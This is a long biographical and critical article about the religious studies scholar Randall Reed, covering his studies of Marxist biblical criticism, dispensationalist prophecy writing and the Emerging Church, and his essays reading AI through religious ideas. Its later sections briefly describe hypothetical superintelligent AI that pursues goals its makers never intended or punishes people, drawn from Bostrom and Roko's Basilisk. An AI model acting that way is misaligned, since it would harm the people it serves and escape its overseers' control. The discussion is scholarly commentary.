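# Randall Reed: career and path from New Testament studies to artificial intelligence

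## Education, university post and professional roles

Randall W. Reed is Professor of Religious Studies at Appalachian State University, a public university in Boone, North Carolina. He trained as a sociologist of religion and wrote first about New Testament scholarship, then about younger Americans and the churches, and since about 2018 mainly about religion and artificial intelligence (AI). He co-chairs the group on AI and religion at the American Academy of Religion (AAR), the main North American scholarly society for the study of religion. On his Appalachian State faculty page, he describes his current interests as the relationship between religion and technology and the future of religion.

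### Religious studies and some of its terms

Religious studies is the academic study of religions as human activity, and it does not presuppose that any of them is true. Theologians usually work from within a religious tradition. A Christian theologian may ask what Christians ought to believe about God, and will give scripture some authority over the answer. A scholar of religious studies is more likely to ask who wrote the scripture, who reads it now, and what they get from reading it. Many people do both kinds of work, and the AAR includes both.

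Unlike a state university, a seminary can hold its teachers to a doctrine, and the history of Reed's department includes an example of how this can affect a scholar. William Strickland, a professor of New Testament, became the department's chair in 1966. According to Appalachian State University's *The Department*, Strickland and two others had come under pressure to resign from Southeastern Baptist Theological Seminary for embracing the methods of Rudolf Bultmann, the German scholar who treated much of the New Testament's picture of the world as myth.

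Reed's early work draws on the sociology of religion, the study of how religious beliefs, groups and practices work in society. One recurring concern is apocalypticism, the belief that the present world will soon end through divine intervention and judgement. The best-known biblical examples are the books of Daniel and Revelation. The expected timing matters to sociologists because people who think God will replace the social order within their lifetimes may see little point in reforming it.

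An ideology is a group's system of ideas about how society works and how it ought to be. Marxists add that such a system also serves the interests of some group, often without its holders noticing, and this applies to scholars as much as to the people they study. In *Diagnosing an Allergic Reaction* (2012), Neil Elliott complained that experts on the apostle Paul avoid categories such as economic class and class struggle, and so discuss ancient poverty and power in terms too abstract and cheerful to be accurate. He attributed this to capitalist ideology within biblical studies. Reed's first book, *A Clash of Ideologies* (2010), was about the same field, but Reed's concern was that scholars were combining Marxism with religious ideas that contradict it.

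### Degrees

The Elizabethton Star, a small-town Tennessee newspaper, gives the fullest account of Reed's education. Its 2024 article *App State Professor to present workshop on AI's impact on religion* lists a bachelor's degree from California State University, Northridge, a master's from Claremont Graduate University, and a doctorate in "the psychology/sociology of religion" from the Divinity School of the University of Chicago. *Randall Reed*, a profile on the website of AI and Faith, an organization to which he belongs, lists the doctorate as a PhD in the sociology of religion from Chicago.

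The newspaper's reliability is open to question because the same item credits Reed with two published books on AI and religion and a third on the way. His first two books were about New Testament studies and about millennials and the Emerging Church, a loose movement, largely from within evangelicalism, that questioned its theology and politics. Only the third, written with the ethicist Tracy Trothen, is about AI. Someone evidently confused the subjects of the three books. The degrees are more straightforward, and a second source supports the Chicago doctorate. The bachelor's degree has some support from California State University, Northridge, which filed the newspaper item under alumni news, although the university only reprinted the paper's sentence and added no record of its own.

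The subjects and dates of Reed's first two degrees, the year of his doctorate, the title of his dissertation and the name of his adviser have not been established. The adviser may have been Martin Riesebrodt, a sociologist of religion at Chicago whose theory of religion Reed later used, but this is only a guess. In an endorsement on the bookseller Eden's page for Reed's 2010 book, *A Clash of Ideologies*, Riesebrodt called it a "most competent and astute critical study" and remarked that New Testament scholars had often borrowed from social science with a theological agenda in mind. But academics endorse books by people they never taught, and Riesebrodt did not mention having supervised Reed.

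### Appalachian State University

Reed joined Appalachian State University in 2007 to teach biblical studies. According to the department's history, he was one of a series of hires meant to bring in different methods for studying religion, in his case sociology. Thomas Ellis, a specialist in Hinduism with an interest in theory, had come in 2005, and Shawn Arthur, who taught Chinese religion and the anthropology of religion, in 2006. The Elizabethton Star reported in April 2024 that Reed had been at the university for nearly 17 years, which is consistent with the 2007 date.

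In the fall of 2007 the department began to offer religious studies as its own major; until then undergraduates had taken a joint degree in philosophy and religion. A revision of the university's general education requirements then changed enrollment in unexpected ways. Between 2007–08 and 2011–12, enrollment in Hebrew Bible fell by 46.5%, while New Testament grew by 75%, to 1,037 students in a year, the most in the department's history. By 2015 New Testament was losing students too, and the faculty responded with introductory courses on films, imaginary worlds and contemporary issues. The figures show that a biblical scholar there had to do much of their teaching in large classes for students majoring in other subjects, but they cover the whole department and do not show how many of the students were Reed's.

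In 2009 Reed and the philosopher Jack Kwong began taking students to Rome and Paris for a summer course called "Love, Sex, and Power in the History of Christianity". Laura Ammon, a historian of religion who arrived in 2010, joined them in some years. She also co-wrote Reed's 2019 article on home AI devices such as Amazon's Alexa.

No public source gives the dates of Reed's promotions, so they have to be inferred from job titles that other people printed. Reed was an assistant professor, the usual entry rank on the American tenure track, when the first book appeared. Schweitzer Online's *A Clash of Ideologies*, a German bookseller's listing, dates the electronic edition to April 2010. Wild Goose Festival's *Randy Reed*, a speaker's biography, lists Reed as an associate professor with a co-edited book due out in 2017. The biography was still on the festival's 2019 website, but it must predate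 the book's publication in 2018.

Reed seems to have become a full professor fairly soon afterwards. An undated profile from The Religious Studies Project, which produces podcasts on the academic study of religion, gives Reed's title as "Professor of Religion" and lists the Alexa article, published in 2019, as forthcoming. Together, the two biographies suggest that the second promotion came between about 2017 and 2019. These dates are uncertain because speakers' biographies can be out of date and Americans often use "professor" for any rank. The university's own announcements confirm that Reed was a full professor by 2024.

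Appalachian State University's College of Arts and Sciences named Reed its Tenure-Track Teacher of the Year for 2023–24 and a member of its Academy of Outstanding Teachers, according to *Announcing the 2024 College of Arts and Sciences Award Recipients* (2024). It presented the awards at a lunch on November 21, 2024. Elizabeth Shay, who chaired the committee and had won the prize the year before, cited Reed's range, from first-year general education courses to specialized ones for majors, and a "vigorous exploration and piloting of new and emerging information technology in the humanities". So by then, the interest in AI had become part of Reed's reputation as a teacher as well as a researcher.

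Appalachian State University's *Academy of Outstanding Teachers and Outstanding Teachers of the Year Awards* describes a single process for both honors. Colleagues, staff, alumni and students can nominate a teacher, though students may not nominate their current teachers. Nominees submit a statement of teaching philosophy, syllabi, student evaluations, reviews by colleagues and sample assignments. The committee's tenured and tenure-track members recommend up to three of their peers for the Academy, and the whole committee picks the teacher of the year from those names. The winner receives up to $1,000. Four members of Reed's department had won since the college created the prize in 1988, most recently the philosopher Kim Hall in 2008–09.

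Outside regular courses, Reed runs an undergraduate research group every semester. Any student majoring or minoring in religious studies can ask to join, and members work with Reed on AI, virtual reality and the future of religion. The group runs more like a laboratory than the way most humanities professors work. The college's awards committee noted in its citation that the group has given students a part in research that uses software. *Randall Reed*, a 2025 contributor profile from the Social Science Research Council, lists two projects Reed was then directing, "Digital Jesus", a set of simulations of Jesus based on different ancient texts, and a study of how audiences react to religious art made by AI.

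### The American Academy of Religion

The AAR holds its annual meeting in November with the Society of Biblical Literature (SBL), its counterpart for biblical scholars. Small groups of members plan most of the program. Each group publishes a call for papers, chooses among the proposals and runs its own sessions. A seminar is a temporary group that works through a topic, while a program unit lasts longer.

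In an interview with the American Academy of Religion (AAR), which Appalachian State University announced on March 9, 2026, Reed recalled attending the AAR's meetings since undergraduate days. Reed said that the preliminary interview for the Appalachian State job was at an annual meeting and that the two most recent books grew out of contacts made in AAR seminars and units. Reed added that "almost every thing I have ever written started out as a presentation" at a national or regional meeting. The AAR was asking members what they liked about membership, so favorable answers were likely. Still, the claim about the books fits what is known of the latest one, whose co-author, Trothen, is also Reed's co-chair.

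The group on AI and religion goes back to at least 2018, when Calvin Mercer, a scholar of religion, reviewed a proposal for an AAR consultation on the subject and wrote a letter supporting it, according to East Carolina University's *Reviewed and Wrote Letter of Support*. The entry does not list the proposers, so Reed's part in the proposal is uncertain. In November 2019 the seminar met in San Diego, where Reed chaired a session called "Surveying the Landscape". According to the AI and Religion Seminar's *Artificial Intelligence and Religion Seminar Sessions at AAR 2019* (2019), speakers covered a wide range of topics, including a roadmap for AI and Jewish thought and Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it.

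A second session that afternoon was for experiments. The organizers of the AI and Religion Seminar (2019) posted the papers online beforehand so that most of the time could go to discussion. The call for papers in the American Academy of Religion's *Artificial Intelligence and Religion Seminar* (2023) again had one session for theory and one for experiments, and it still required papers in advance, with 4,000 to 7,000 words due by mid-October, about a month before the meeting. A speaker who meets that deadline arrives with a draft article, which helps to explain why so many of Reed's talks became publications.

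The 2023 seminar covered narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task, such as classifying texts, and the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could work competently across many domains, as a person can. Its organizers were already trying to set up something more permanent that year. Reed and Trothen chaired an additional exploratory session, and a panel in San Antonio discussed how AI might affect religion and the study of it. The American Academy of Religion's *The A.I. Revolution* (2023) lists the panelists as the steering committee of "a possible future permanent unit". The academy had approved the unit by the time of the call for the 2025 meeting.

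According to the unit's statement of purpose, in the American Academy of Religion's *Artificial Intelligence and Religion Unit* (2025), members are to discuss both how AI affects religion and religious studies and how people use religious language and concepts when they talk about AI. The second topic considerably widens the subject, since it lets scholars of religion study software engineers who have no religion. It is also a favorite theme of Reed's. He told the Elizabethton Star that when the founders and developers of AI speak, "it's amazing how often they fall into the language of religion."

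Reed and Trothen, a professor of ethics at Queen's University in Canada, still chaired the unit when it called for papers for November 2026. A steering committee of five helps them choose papers. The chairs can see who submitted each proposal, but the committee judges them without names until the final decisions. In its call, *Artificial Intelligence and Religion Unit* (American Academy of Religion, 2026), the unit asked whether AI could have or acquire sentience, consciousness or personhood. It cited research from the fall of 2025 as a reason to think the question less settled than many had supposed, and suggested that religions might help because they have long experience with the idea of other intelligent beings, such as gods, spirits and angels. The unit also planned joint sessions with four other groups, on art and literature, ritual, labor and class, and Korean religions, whereas in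 2023 the seminar had planned two sessions, neither of them joint.

The co-chairs also teach skills. For the 2025 meeting in Boston, they scheduled a daylong workshop on technology and the humanities, called THATCamp, on the Friday before the main program. Publishers Weekly's *A Cautious Amen to AI* (2025) counted more than a dozen sessions on technology at that meeting, so the subject had spread well beyond Reed and Trothen's unit.

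### AI and Faith

Reed has been a contributing fellow since January 2024 of AI and Faith, an organization that brings people from different religious traditions into discussions of AI ethics. It keeps a public directory of experts, has a research director, and publishes articles and a newsletter. Reed's directory entry lists no duties, and the fellowship appears to be an affiliation alongside the university post.

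AI and Faith approaches the subject from a more theological angle than Reed's department does. Its report on the Boston meeting, *Highlights from the American Academy of Religion Conference*, described most papers on AI as dealing mainly with empirical and technological matters, with little theological reflection. A sociologist of religion may not consider that a fault, but Reed also speaks to believers in their own terms. In April 2024, before a three-hour public workshop at First Presbyterian Church in Elizabethton, he called himself "cautiously optimistic" about AI and said that a clearer understanding of it could help people see "our relationship to God in new and interesting ways".

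## Studies of apocalyptic belief, ideology and church movements

Before turning to AI, Reed studied texts, including New Testament scholarship, prophecy novels and books by dissenting evangelicals. He asked several times whether religious ideas lead people to challenge their society or to put up with it. He first approached this question through the work of other biblical scholars.

### Marxism and the New Testament

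*A Clash of Ideologies* (2010) is about how some New Testament scholars in the United States combined Marxism, apocalypticism and liberation theology. Liberation theology is a Christian movement, strongest in Latin America from the 1960s, that reads the Bible from the side of the poor. According to the publisher's description on Eden's page, the three systems' basic presuppositions are "ultimately at odds with one another", and Reed traces how scholars tried to overcome this conflict.

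Boer (2007), in *Twenty-five Years of Marxist Biblical Criticism*, looked for the background of the Marxist work of that time in liberation, materialist and political theologies, so religious commitments were present early on. Liberation theologians, few of whom were biblical specialists, in turn tended to take over the methods and many of the conclusions of academic New Testament scholars, according to *Theology of Liberation and Its Gift to Exegesis* (1985).

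Reed gives each of the three systems a chapter before turning to the scholars. The first, on religion and Marxism, traces Marx's view of religion from 1842, when he wrote that Christianity teaches submission to every authority and so gives no way to tell a good state from a bad one. A year later Marx compared Judaism and Christianity to snake skins that humanity had shed. In 1844, in the passage on the opium of the people, he wrote that religion is an expression of real suffering and a protest against it, but offers only illusory happiness. Reed compares capitalism to a disease and religion to its symptom. In this comparison, criticizing religion soothes the symptom without curing the disease.

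In *The German Ideology*, Marx added that religion has no independent history. People change how they produce things, and their ideas change as a result. Reed calls religion on this view "epiphenomenal", meaning a by-product of material life, and concludes that altering the ideology cannot bring about real change.

A liberation theologian would find this awkward, because in Marx's view someone who hopes that a better reading of the Bible will help to free the poor is treating the symptom. Apocalyptic believers are even further from Marx, since they expect God to overturn the social order, while Marxists expect people to do it through conflict over work and property. William Arnal, a scholar of early Christianity who endorsed the book, called the incompatibility between Marxist materialism and any religious project of emancipation "irresolvable".

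*A Clash of Ideologies* devotes a whole chapter to only one scholar, Richard A. Horsley. In his article *Jesus movements and the renewal of Israel* (2006), Horsley described how large numbers of Galilean, Samaritan and Judean peasants responded eagerly to peasant prophets. These prophets announced that God was about to free the people from oppressive rulers and restore cooperative community life under "traditional divine principles of justice".

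A Marxist could accept much of this. The historian Geoffrey de Ste. Croix, whose work Elliott summarizes, defined class by people's relationships in production, and class struggle as exploitation and resistance to it. In the Roman world, the propertied class lived off slavery, other unfree labor, and taxes on farm work, so whatever their prophets told them, peasants had material reasons to resist. But Marx would see the prophecy itself as a product of those conditions. A scholar who treats divine justice as a real force, or as a standard for politics today, is giving a theological explanation. Readers can take Horsley's sentence as theology or as a historian's report of what others believed.

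Another problem with accusing Horsley of inconsistency is that, as far as Elliott knew, Horsley had never called his own work Marxist. A scholar who never accepted Marx's theory of religion does not contradict himself by ignoring it. Elliott thought Marxist interpretation of the Bible was scarce, whereas Reed's publisher wrote that Marxism had "a prominent place" in American New Testament studies. Both may be right if most of the Marxism was implicit. Norman Gottwald, a scholar of the Hebrew Bible, reportedly spoke of a high level of "implicit Marxism" in the field, meaning growing attention to ideology, economics and empire.

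Much therefore depends on whether a scholar can adopt Marx's analysis of class without his view of religion. Russell McCutcheon, a theorist of religion at the University of Alabama, praised the book for resisting that kind of borrowing. In an endorsement on Eden's page, he complained that biblical scholars had long treated theory "like a snowblower", a machine for moving around material whose meaning is already there. He attributes to Reed the alternative view that a theory determines what counts as significant and that each theory has drawbacks. This seems a good objection to scholars who want the authority of both Marx and scripture for a political program, but a weaker one to historians who only want to know who paid the taxes.

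Marxists have also disagreed about religion. Reed acknowledged that the sample of Marxist thinkers was selective and said the aim was to find a general trend. *Reimagining God's Kingdom* recounts that Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, praised the radical preacher Thomas Müntzer as a forerunner of Marxism, although Müntzer took up arms partly because he hoped Christ's kingdom was about to arrive. The sociologist Michael Löwy went further. According to Marxists Internet Archive's *The Availability of Utopian Thought*, he wanted to reclaim a spiritual or utopian dimension for revolutionary Marxism, and saw Latin America's "liberationist Christianity" as a vast social movement with far-reaching political effects. A reader who agrees with Löwy will think that the clash Reed describes is with the early Marx, and that later Marxists can address it.

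Apocalypticism may be easier to reconcile with Marxism than liberation theology is, at least as an object of study. James Crossley and Robert Myles's *Jesus: A Life in Class Conflict* (2023) is a later attempt to combine the two. According to New Books Network's summary, they argue that deprivation among the peasants of Galilee and Judea allowed a "revolutionary millenarianism" to take hold, a hope that God's rule would soon reverse the positions of rich and poor. Their explanation does not require the hope to be true, whereas liberation theologians usually need the Bible to have some authority.

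Elliott, drawing on the work of Steve Friesen, cites Adolf Deissmann as an example of ideology among biblical scholars themselves. Deissmann, a German scholar, described the apostle Paul's churches as a cross-section of society, with members mostly from the middle and lower strata. He wrote his main statement on the subject for a 1908 meeting of a Lutheran organization that wanted to hold back Germany's Marxist Social Democrats. His description became the consensus of twentieth-century scholarship, though probably few of the people who repeated it were thinking of that meeting.

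In *The Problem of Ideology in Biblical Studies*, Reed (2011) drew on Marx, the French Marxist Louis Althusser and the Slovenian philosopher Slavoj Žižek to consider from what position a critic can criticize ideology if even the experts are caught up in it. The traditional answer is that science provides a place outside ideology, which fits the Marx of Reed's first chapter, for whom science had already replaced religion as the way to understand the world. Reed preferred Žižek's approach, which is to look for gaps and cracks in the social world and begin the criticism there. For example, a critic might start from a country that promises everyone an equal chance and visibly fails to provide it. With this approach the critic doesn't need a neutral position, but it remains unclear how to tell a real crack from one suggested by the critic's own ideology.

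### Dispensationalism and the promise of escape

Reed's next article was about dispensationalist preachers. Dispensationalism is a Protestant scheme that divides history into eras and expects believers to be taken suddenly to heaven, in an event called the rapture, before a final catastrophe. It spread through the influence of John Nelson Darby, a nineteenth-century Irishman who belonged to a small sect called the Plymouth Brethren. According to the Acton Institute's *How Dispensationalism Got Left Behind*, hardly anyone who lived in America through the 1990s and 2000s can have missed the doctrine of the rapture, whether or not they knew the theology's name.

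By then dispensationalism had lost most of its scholars. According to Current (2023), efforts to systematize and defend it stalled in the 1960s, and few seminaries outside independent fundamentalist ones still teach it. In the same period, a simplified version became very popular with the public. Hal Lindsey's *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970) was the best-selling nonfiction book of its decade. A sociologist studying how the belief spreads therefore has good reason to look at popular books.

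*Of Prophets and Propaganda* (Reed, 2012) examines *Left Behind*, the best-selling series of novels by Tim LaHaye and Jerry Jenkins, and the prophecy writing of the televangelist John Hagee. In *Left Behind*, people who missed the rapture face an Antichrist who gains power with the help of the United Nations. Reed thought that sociologists had not yet worked out how dispensationalist preachers manage to spread their message, and he took concepts from Martin Riesebrodt, the Chicago sociologist who had endorsed *A Clash of Ideologies*.

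Riesebrodt defined religion by its practices. People pray, preach, fast and so on because they suppose that superhuman powers exist and can protect or save them. One library catalog lists Reed's article as a review of Riesebrodt's *Cultus und Heilsversprechen*, whose title means roughly "worship and promises of salvation", although Reed was applying the theory to new material as well as discussing it. The argument has four parts:

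- **Demand.** People who feel safe do not look for a rescuer. Dispensationalists create the demand, in Reed's account, by interpreting current events through their scenario of the end, so that the news becomes evidence that the rapture is near and that global doom will follow.
- **Legitimation.** A preacher also needs some standing to make such claims. For dispensationalists, an obvious source is the Bible, taken as a forecast that anyone can read. A writer for Christianity Today (2023) remembers a father asking a seminary professor, "Doesn't it just mean what it says?" A preacher whose audience thinks this way has little need of support from the seminaries.
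- **Discursive practices.** These are the ways in which people communicate about the superhuman powers, such as sermons, books and, here, novels. Reed calls the dispensationalists' discourse propaganda. It promises escape from the very cataclysm that they have just taught their audience to expect.
- **Regulation of behavior.** The preachers attach rules to the promise, and Reed argues that they use these to try to constrain and control what their followers do.

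The first part helps explain how the message survives failed expectations. The scenario sets no date, so a preacher can fit each new war or disaster into it. Reed later noticed apocalyptic patterns in predictions about AI too.

Hagee has always done more than wait for the end. In 2023 he opened the first speech of Nikki Haley's presidential campaign with a prayer and praised her as a "defender of Israel", as Christianity Today reported. Even believers with little interest in social reform can follow foreign policy closely when one country is central to their account of the end times.

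Reed's evidence consists of texts, which limits what he can show. A novel or prophecy book is good evidence of what its author wants readers to fear and do, but much weaker evidence that it caused that fear or changed how readers behaved. Some readers may have bought the books because they already believed in the rapture, in which case the writers were meeting an existing demand, and others may have wanted a thriller.

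In *Keeping the End in Mind*, Guest drew on social-scientific research into how evangelicals read, and argued that they accept some parts of the *Left Behind* novels and resist others. In his view, both scholars and the public had treated the novels too much as instruments and had missed what they express about a varied evangelical identity. His argument poses a serious problem for any theory of propaganda that is about effects. Reed's claim about behavior is more modest, since he writes that the preachers "seek to" control their followers. Finding out whether they succeed would require interviewing the followers or surveying them before and after.

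### The Emerging Church

After studying evangelicals waiting for the rapture, Reed next turned to some who had become unhappy with evangelicalism. In *Emerging treason?*, Reed (2014) presented the Emerging Church as a response to a crisis. Evangelical churches were losing young people and had a reputation for being intolerant, judgmental and right-wing, and many in the Emerging Church were trying to build a Christianity without these problems. Reed argued that several of its thinkers, by challenging evangelical theology, were also supplying material for a critique of the American political and economic system.

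Reed used three examples. Shane Claiborne is associated with New Monasticism, whose members share households and possessions, often in poor neighborhoods. He is also associated with the Red Letter Christians, named after Bibles that print Jesus's words in red. Brian McLaren, a former pastor, had recently published *Why Did Jesus, Moses, the Buddha, and Mohammed Cross the Road?*, about how Christians can keep a strong identity without hostility to other religions. Peter Rollins, a writer from Northern Ireland, claims to be an heir of the radical theological tradition and draws on Žižek, whose approach to ideology Reed had recommended three years earlier.

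The "treason" in the title presumably refers to loyalty. If American evangelicals have tied being a good Christian to being a good American, a theologian who separates the two is acting politically, even in a book about the Gospels or other faiths. Claiborne's case is perhaps the clearest because his critique is also a way of living, in which people pool their money and so need less from the economy. Reed wrote that the three provide "fodder, to varying degrees", and he left open whether their ideas would become a real challenge or whether the status quo would reabsorb or marginalize them.

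This view of religion is more hopeful than the one in the first chapter of *A Clash of Ideologies*, where Marx treats religious ideas as by-products that cannot change society by themselves. The two views are compatible, but only barely. Reed did not describe the Emerging Church thinkers as Marxists, and a by-product of social strain can still show people where the strain is. His open ending is also consistent with the Marxist prediction that a new theology will change little while the economy stays the same.

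D.A. Carson, an evangelical New Testament scholar and critic of the movement, said in PBS's *D.A. Carson Extended Interview* that most of its leaders probably came from a culturally conservative background and had little biblical or theological training. He worried about people who join a community for its benefits without caring whether its beliefs are true. Reed and Carson both describe people reacting against conservative churches, but Reed found the beginnings of a political critique in that reaction, while Carson mainly saw bad theology.

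Three well-known authors are also a small sample, and they may not resemble the clergy who share their label. The political scientists Ryan Burge and Paul Djupe had better evidence. Their paper *Truly Inclusive or Uniformly Liberal?* (2014) used what they believed to be the first dataset recording whether Protestant clergy identified with the movement, which let them compare those who did with other clergy from the same denominations. Tony Jones, himself an Emerging Church author, reported in a summary on the religion website Patheos that about 7% of the clergy identified as emergent, from 1% of Southern Baptists to 14% in the Disciples of Christ.

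| | Emergent clergy | Other clergy |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal on political issues | 52% | 28% |
| Conservative on political issues | 28% | 61% |
| Women | 20% | 10% |

The questions covered gay marriage, abortion, the environment, international affairs, school prayer and the role of government. Emergent clergy were further to the left on average, but their views were spread widely rather than clustered at the liberal end. Burge and Djupe concluded that emergent clergy were diverse and inclusive, as they said they were.

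More than a quarter of the movement's clergy in the sample were conservative, which suggests that the movement as a whole did not share the politics of Claiborne or McLaren. The results do not refute Reed, who had written that the movement was "not a monolith" and made his claim only about certain perspectives within it. The survey also did not test that claim directly, because a pastor's views on gay marriage, school prayer or abortion do not determine whether the pastor objects to capitalism. The sample came from denominations, so it left out independent churches, including those of some of the movement's prominent pastors.

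In a second article, Burge and Djupe looked at how emergent clergy run their churches. *The Emerging Church Is What It Says It Is* (Patheos, 2015) reports that 47% of emergent clergy called themselves progressive, compared with 17% of clergy overall. They were also more committed to open discussion, though the questions on this covered only adult education, and they were convinced that not all religions are equally good. Carson's picture of people indifferent to truth does not fit them very well. Burge and Djupe suggested, but had not tested, that practice in discussion at church might build the tolerance a democracy needs, which would be a subtler political effect than the one that interested Reed.

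Scholars were still debating what the movement was and why it mattered in 2017, when the *Journal for the Scientific Study of Religion* ran a forum on it. In *An Emergent Threat*, Burge and Djupe (2017) wrote that researchers knew little about how far it had spread into American religion, and studied how other Christian clergy perceived it. Reed contributed an article with Katharine Sarah Moody, a scholar of radical theology.

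In 2018 Reed and Michael Zbaraschuk published an edited volume, *The Emerging Church, Millennials, and Religion*. Millennials, born from about 1981 to 1996, were the young adults whose departure had worried the churches in Reed's 2014 article. The book brought together the question of whether a reformed Christianity could challenge American society and the more basic question of whether enough young people would stay in the churches to try.

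## Essays that interpret AI through religion

Reed came to AI through questions about gods and the end of the world. His first essay on AI was a short response to a podcast. In later articles, he used religious ideas to explain how people imagine AI and, increasingly, how they treat existing AI.

### Narrow AI, AGI and the control of a god

Reed wrote *Down the Rabbit Hole of Artificial Intelligence* in response to a roundtable on AI and religion from The Religious Studies Project. The essay is undated but almost certainly from early 2017. The project recorded the roundtable in September 2016 and released it in February 2017, according to Singler and Cotter's *Artificial Intelligence and Religion* (2020). Reed called the podcast "recent" and mentioned a robot, Kuri, that had "just premiered" at CES, the electronics show held each January. The biography beside the essay mentions later work,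 but it also accompanies an essay Reed wrote in about 2020.

Reed begins with a customer service chat about a missing package. FedEx had not contacted him about a delivery time as promised, so he opened a chat on its website with an agent called Clarissa A. The agent looked up the shipment, gave him another department's number and apologized at length, writing that it would "really ease my heart" to handle the request personally. Reed could not tell whether Clarissa was a person. He posted the exchange on Facebook, where his friends, mostly academics, all thought Clarissa was probably a chatbot, though many conceded that it might be a person following a strict script. He compared his discomfort to the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel about robots that look almost human.

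If Clarissa was a chatbot, it was a narrow AI that could find packages and do little else. Reed suggested that a question about Donald Trump or the Steelers football team might have exposed it immediately. An AGI could have answered, made plans, learned and improved itself. He thought that narrow AI raised few religious questions, since nobody would try to convert Clarissa or believe that it had a soul. He asked Alexa and Google Home what their religion was. Both declined to answer, and Google Home added, "I guess I wasn't programmed to be religious."

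This distinction has become less useful. Today's chatbots can discuss the package, the Steelers and Trump in one conversation, so they would pass Reed's test. People also become attached to machines that are far from superintelligent. Reed mentioned in passing that a quarter of a million people might have proposed marriage to Alexa, but he did not yet see anything religious in that.

AGI interested Reed more because of what could follow it. He took his argument from *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Human-level intelligence is very hard to achieve, but there is no reason a machine that reached it would stay at that level. It could improve itself repeatedly. Reed wrote that the smartest person in the world may have an IQ of 200, and that the size of the skull limits people to about that. A machine that reached the equivalent of 100 would have no such limit and might soon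 pass everyone. IQ is a poor scale for this argument because it ranks people against other people. Even without a natural ceiling, a machine's progress could be slow.

A machine that did get that far would be "capable of almost anything", in Reed's words, so he called *Superintelligence* one of "the more theologically important books today", though he denied that it was a book of theology. Freud had described God as an illusion, but Bostrom's readers have to consider a being that people really could make and that would fit many definitions of God, and ask what it would want and whether it would be benevolent. Bostrom held that people must work out how to control an AGI before anyone builds one, which Reed restated as the need to "learn how to control God".

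He then quoted the story of the Tower of Babel, in which God sees what the builders have begun and worries that nothing will be impossible for them. With AGI, humans might be in God's position, alarmed by what their own creations can do.

Calling the machine God changes Bostrom's problem. Nobody can control an omnipotent being, so Bostrom's project can succeed only if the machine is less than omnipotent. Its builders also have some influence over what it wants, which no theologian would say of God. But Reed's wording raises questions that an engineer might miss, such as whether a religion would form around an AGI and whether the AGI would accept being called God. He found both possibilities in science fiction. In Isaac Asimov's story "Reason", a robot decides that humans could not have made it and founds its own religion. In Robert Sawyer's *WWW: Wake* series, people mistake a conscious internet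 for God, and as an experiment it tells some of them that they are right.

### One god or many

In *A New Pantheon*, published in the *Journal of Religion & Film* in October 2018, Reed argues that thinkers and filmmakers usually give AI most of the characteristics of a monotheistic god, most often a wrathful one who is hostile to people and punishes them. He traces this picture to Christian apocalypticism. The journal's website misspelled the title as "A New Patheon". In the earlier essay, he had named *The Matrix* and *The Terminator* as expressions of the fear of AGI.

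His counterexample is *Her*, Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a man who falls in love with Samantha, an operating system that exists only as a voice. Samantha eventually leaves him for a non-material existence with other AIs. Reed thinks humans in the film have still created something divine, but it is a pantheon with no interest in apocalyptic wrath, and he expects the religious results to be very different.

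The anthropologist Beth Singler, who had taken part in the 2016 roundtable, discussed Reed's article at some length in *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020). She explains that Reed reduces the monotheistic god to omnipotence, omniscience and omnipresence, and treats perfect goodness as a separate question. He approaches that question through Bostrom's idea of "perverse instantiation", in which a machine pursues its goal in a way its makers never intended. The standard example is an AI with the goal of making paperclips that turns everything it can reach into them.

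Wrath seems to fit the films better than it fits Bostrom's paperclip machine, which is not angry and does not punish sin. The machine is more like a flood than like the God of Revelation, who judges people for what they have done. Roko's Basilisk, the punishing superintelligence from the 2019 AAR seminar, is closer to that God.

Reed suggests "AI henotheism" as a remedy. Henotheists worship one god while accepting that others exist, and Reed uses the word for an arrangement in which an AI lives in community with other AIs and with humans. Presumably the others would restrain an AI that became dangerous, but they would need comparable power and would have to care what happens to people. *Her* is only partly reassuring, since its AIs do no harm but leave without giving the humans who depend on them any say. Reed also asks, "how do we move a god?", which may be the harder problem if the god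 does not need worshippers.

Singler objected mainly to Reed's claim that a superintelligent AI "may become in fact an entity with god-like power". She thought this missed how much the supposedly realistic scenarios, and even the debates about giving AI the right values, came from an apocalyptic culture around science. She agreed on this with Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion whose 2010 book compared hopes for AI with biblical apocalypse. If they are right, Reed cannot treat the films as religious imagination and Bostrom's book as a sober forecast, because the forecasters have absorbed the same stories.

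Someone who got the idea of a dangerous machine from Revelation could still be right about the machine. But Reed had argued that the usual picture of AI comes from Christian apocalypticism, so he needed another reason to think that some of it might come true. Bostrom's argument about self-improvement gives one, but it supports only the part about AI's power. Reed had also written about dispensationalists who read each day's news as confirmation of a scenario they already believed, and Singler made a similar complaint about people who predict AI's future.

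### Home devices and algorithms

Reed's 2019 article with Laura Ammon, which Appalachian State University lists as "Is Alexa My Neighbor: The Religious Future of Home A.I. Devices", discusses the kind of device he had passed over two years earlier. The title adapts a question in Luke's Gospel, where a lawyer who wants to know whom he must love asks Jesus "who is my neighbor?" and Jesus replies with the parable of the Good Samaritan. Applied to Alexa, the question is what people might owe to a machine they live with, and it can arise long before anyone builds an AGI.

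Singler and Cotter discussed a Church of England program for Alexa that at first only recited the Lord's Prayer on request, and later could also give the times of local services. Singler did not find this revolutionary. She had also heard of an algorithm in Dubai that issued fatwas, or Islamic legal opinions, based on previous cases, and of online groups such as the Turing Church that define their spirituality partly through AI.

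In her own research, Singler found 181 tweets from September 2014 to October 2019 in which people spoke of being "blessed by the algorithm". Some were pleased that a platform had recommended their videos to other people, and others that Spotify had picked good songs for them. In the most popular tweet, from March 2018, a Twitter executive reported hearing the phrase from a Lyft driver who had had a good day. Several users mentioned "algorithm gods", which is closer to Reed's pantheon than to his single wrathful god, although many of them were joking.

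In *Gaps in Our Understanding*, a response to the interview, Reed asked why people talk about AI as though it were god-like, setting aside whether it is. He started from the "God of the gaps", the idea that people credit the supernatural with whatever they cannot yet explain, as they did with lightning until science found its causes. Algorithms leave a similar gap because even their creators often cannot say how they reach a decision. People can see the outputs of such a system, known as a black box, but not the reasons for them.

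Reed thought that opacity was only half of the explanation, and that the other half was the power algorithms have over people. A driver or a YouTuber depends on an algorithm for income, and it can bring either "blessing or curse" for no visible reason. This is a better theory than the God of the gaps alone, because most people don't treat their refrigerator as divine even though they can't explain how it works.

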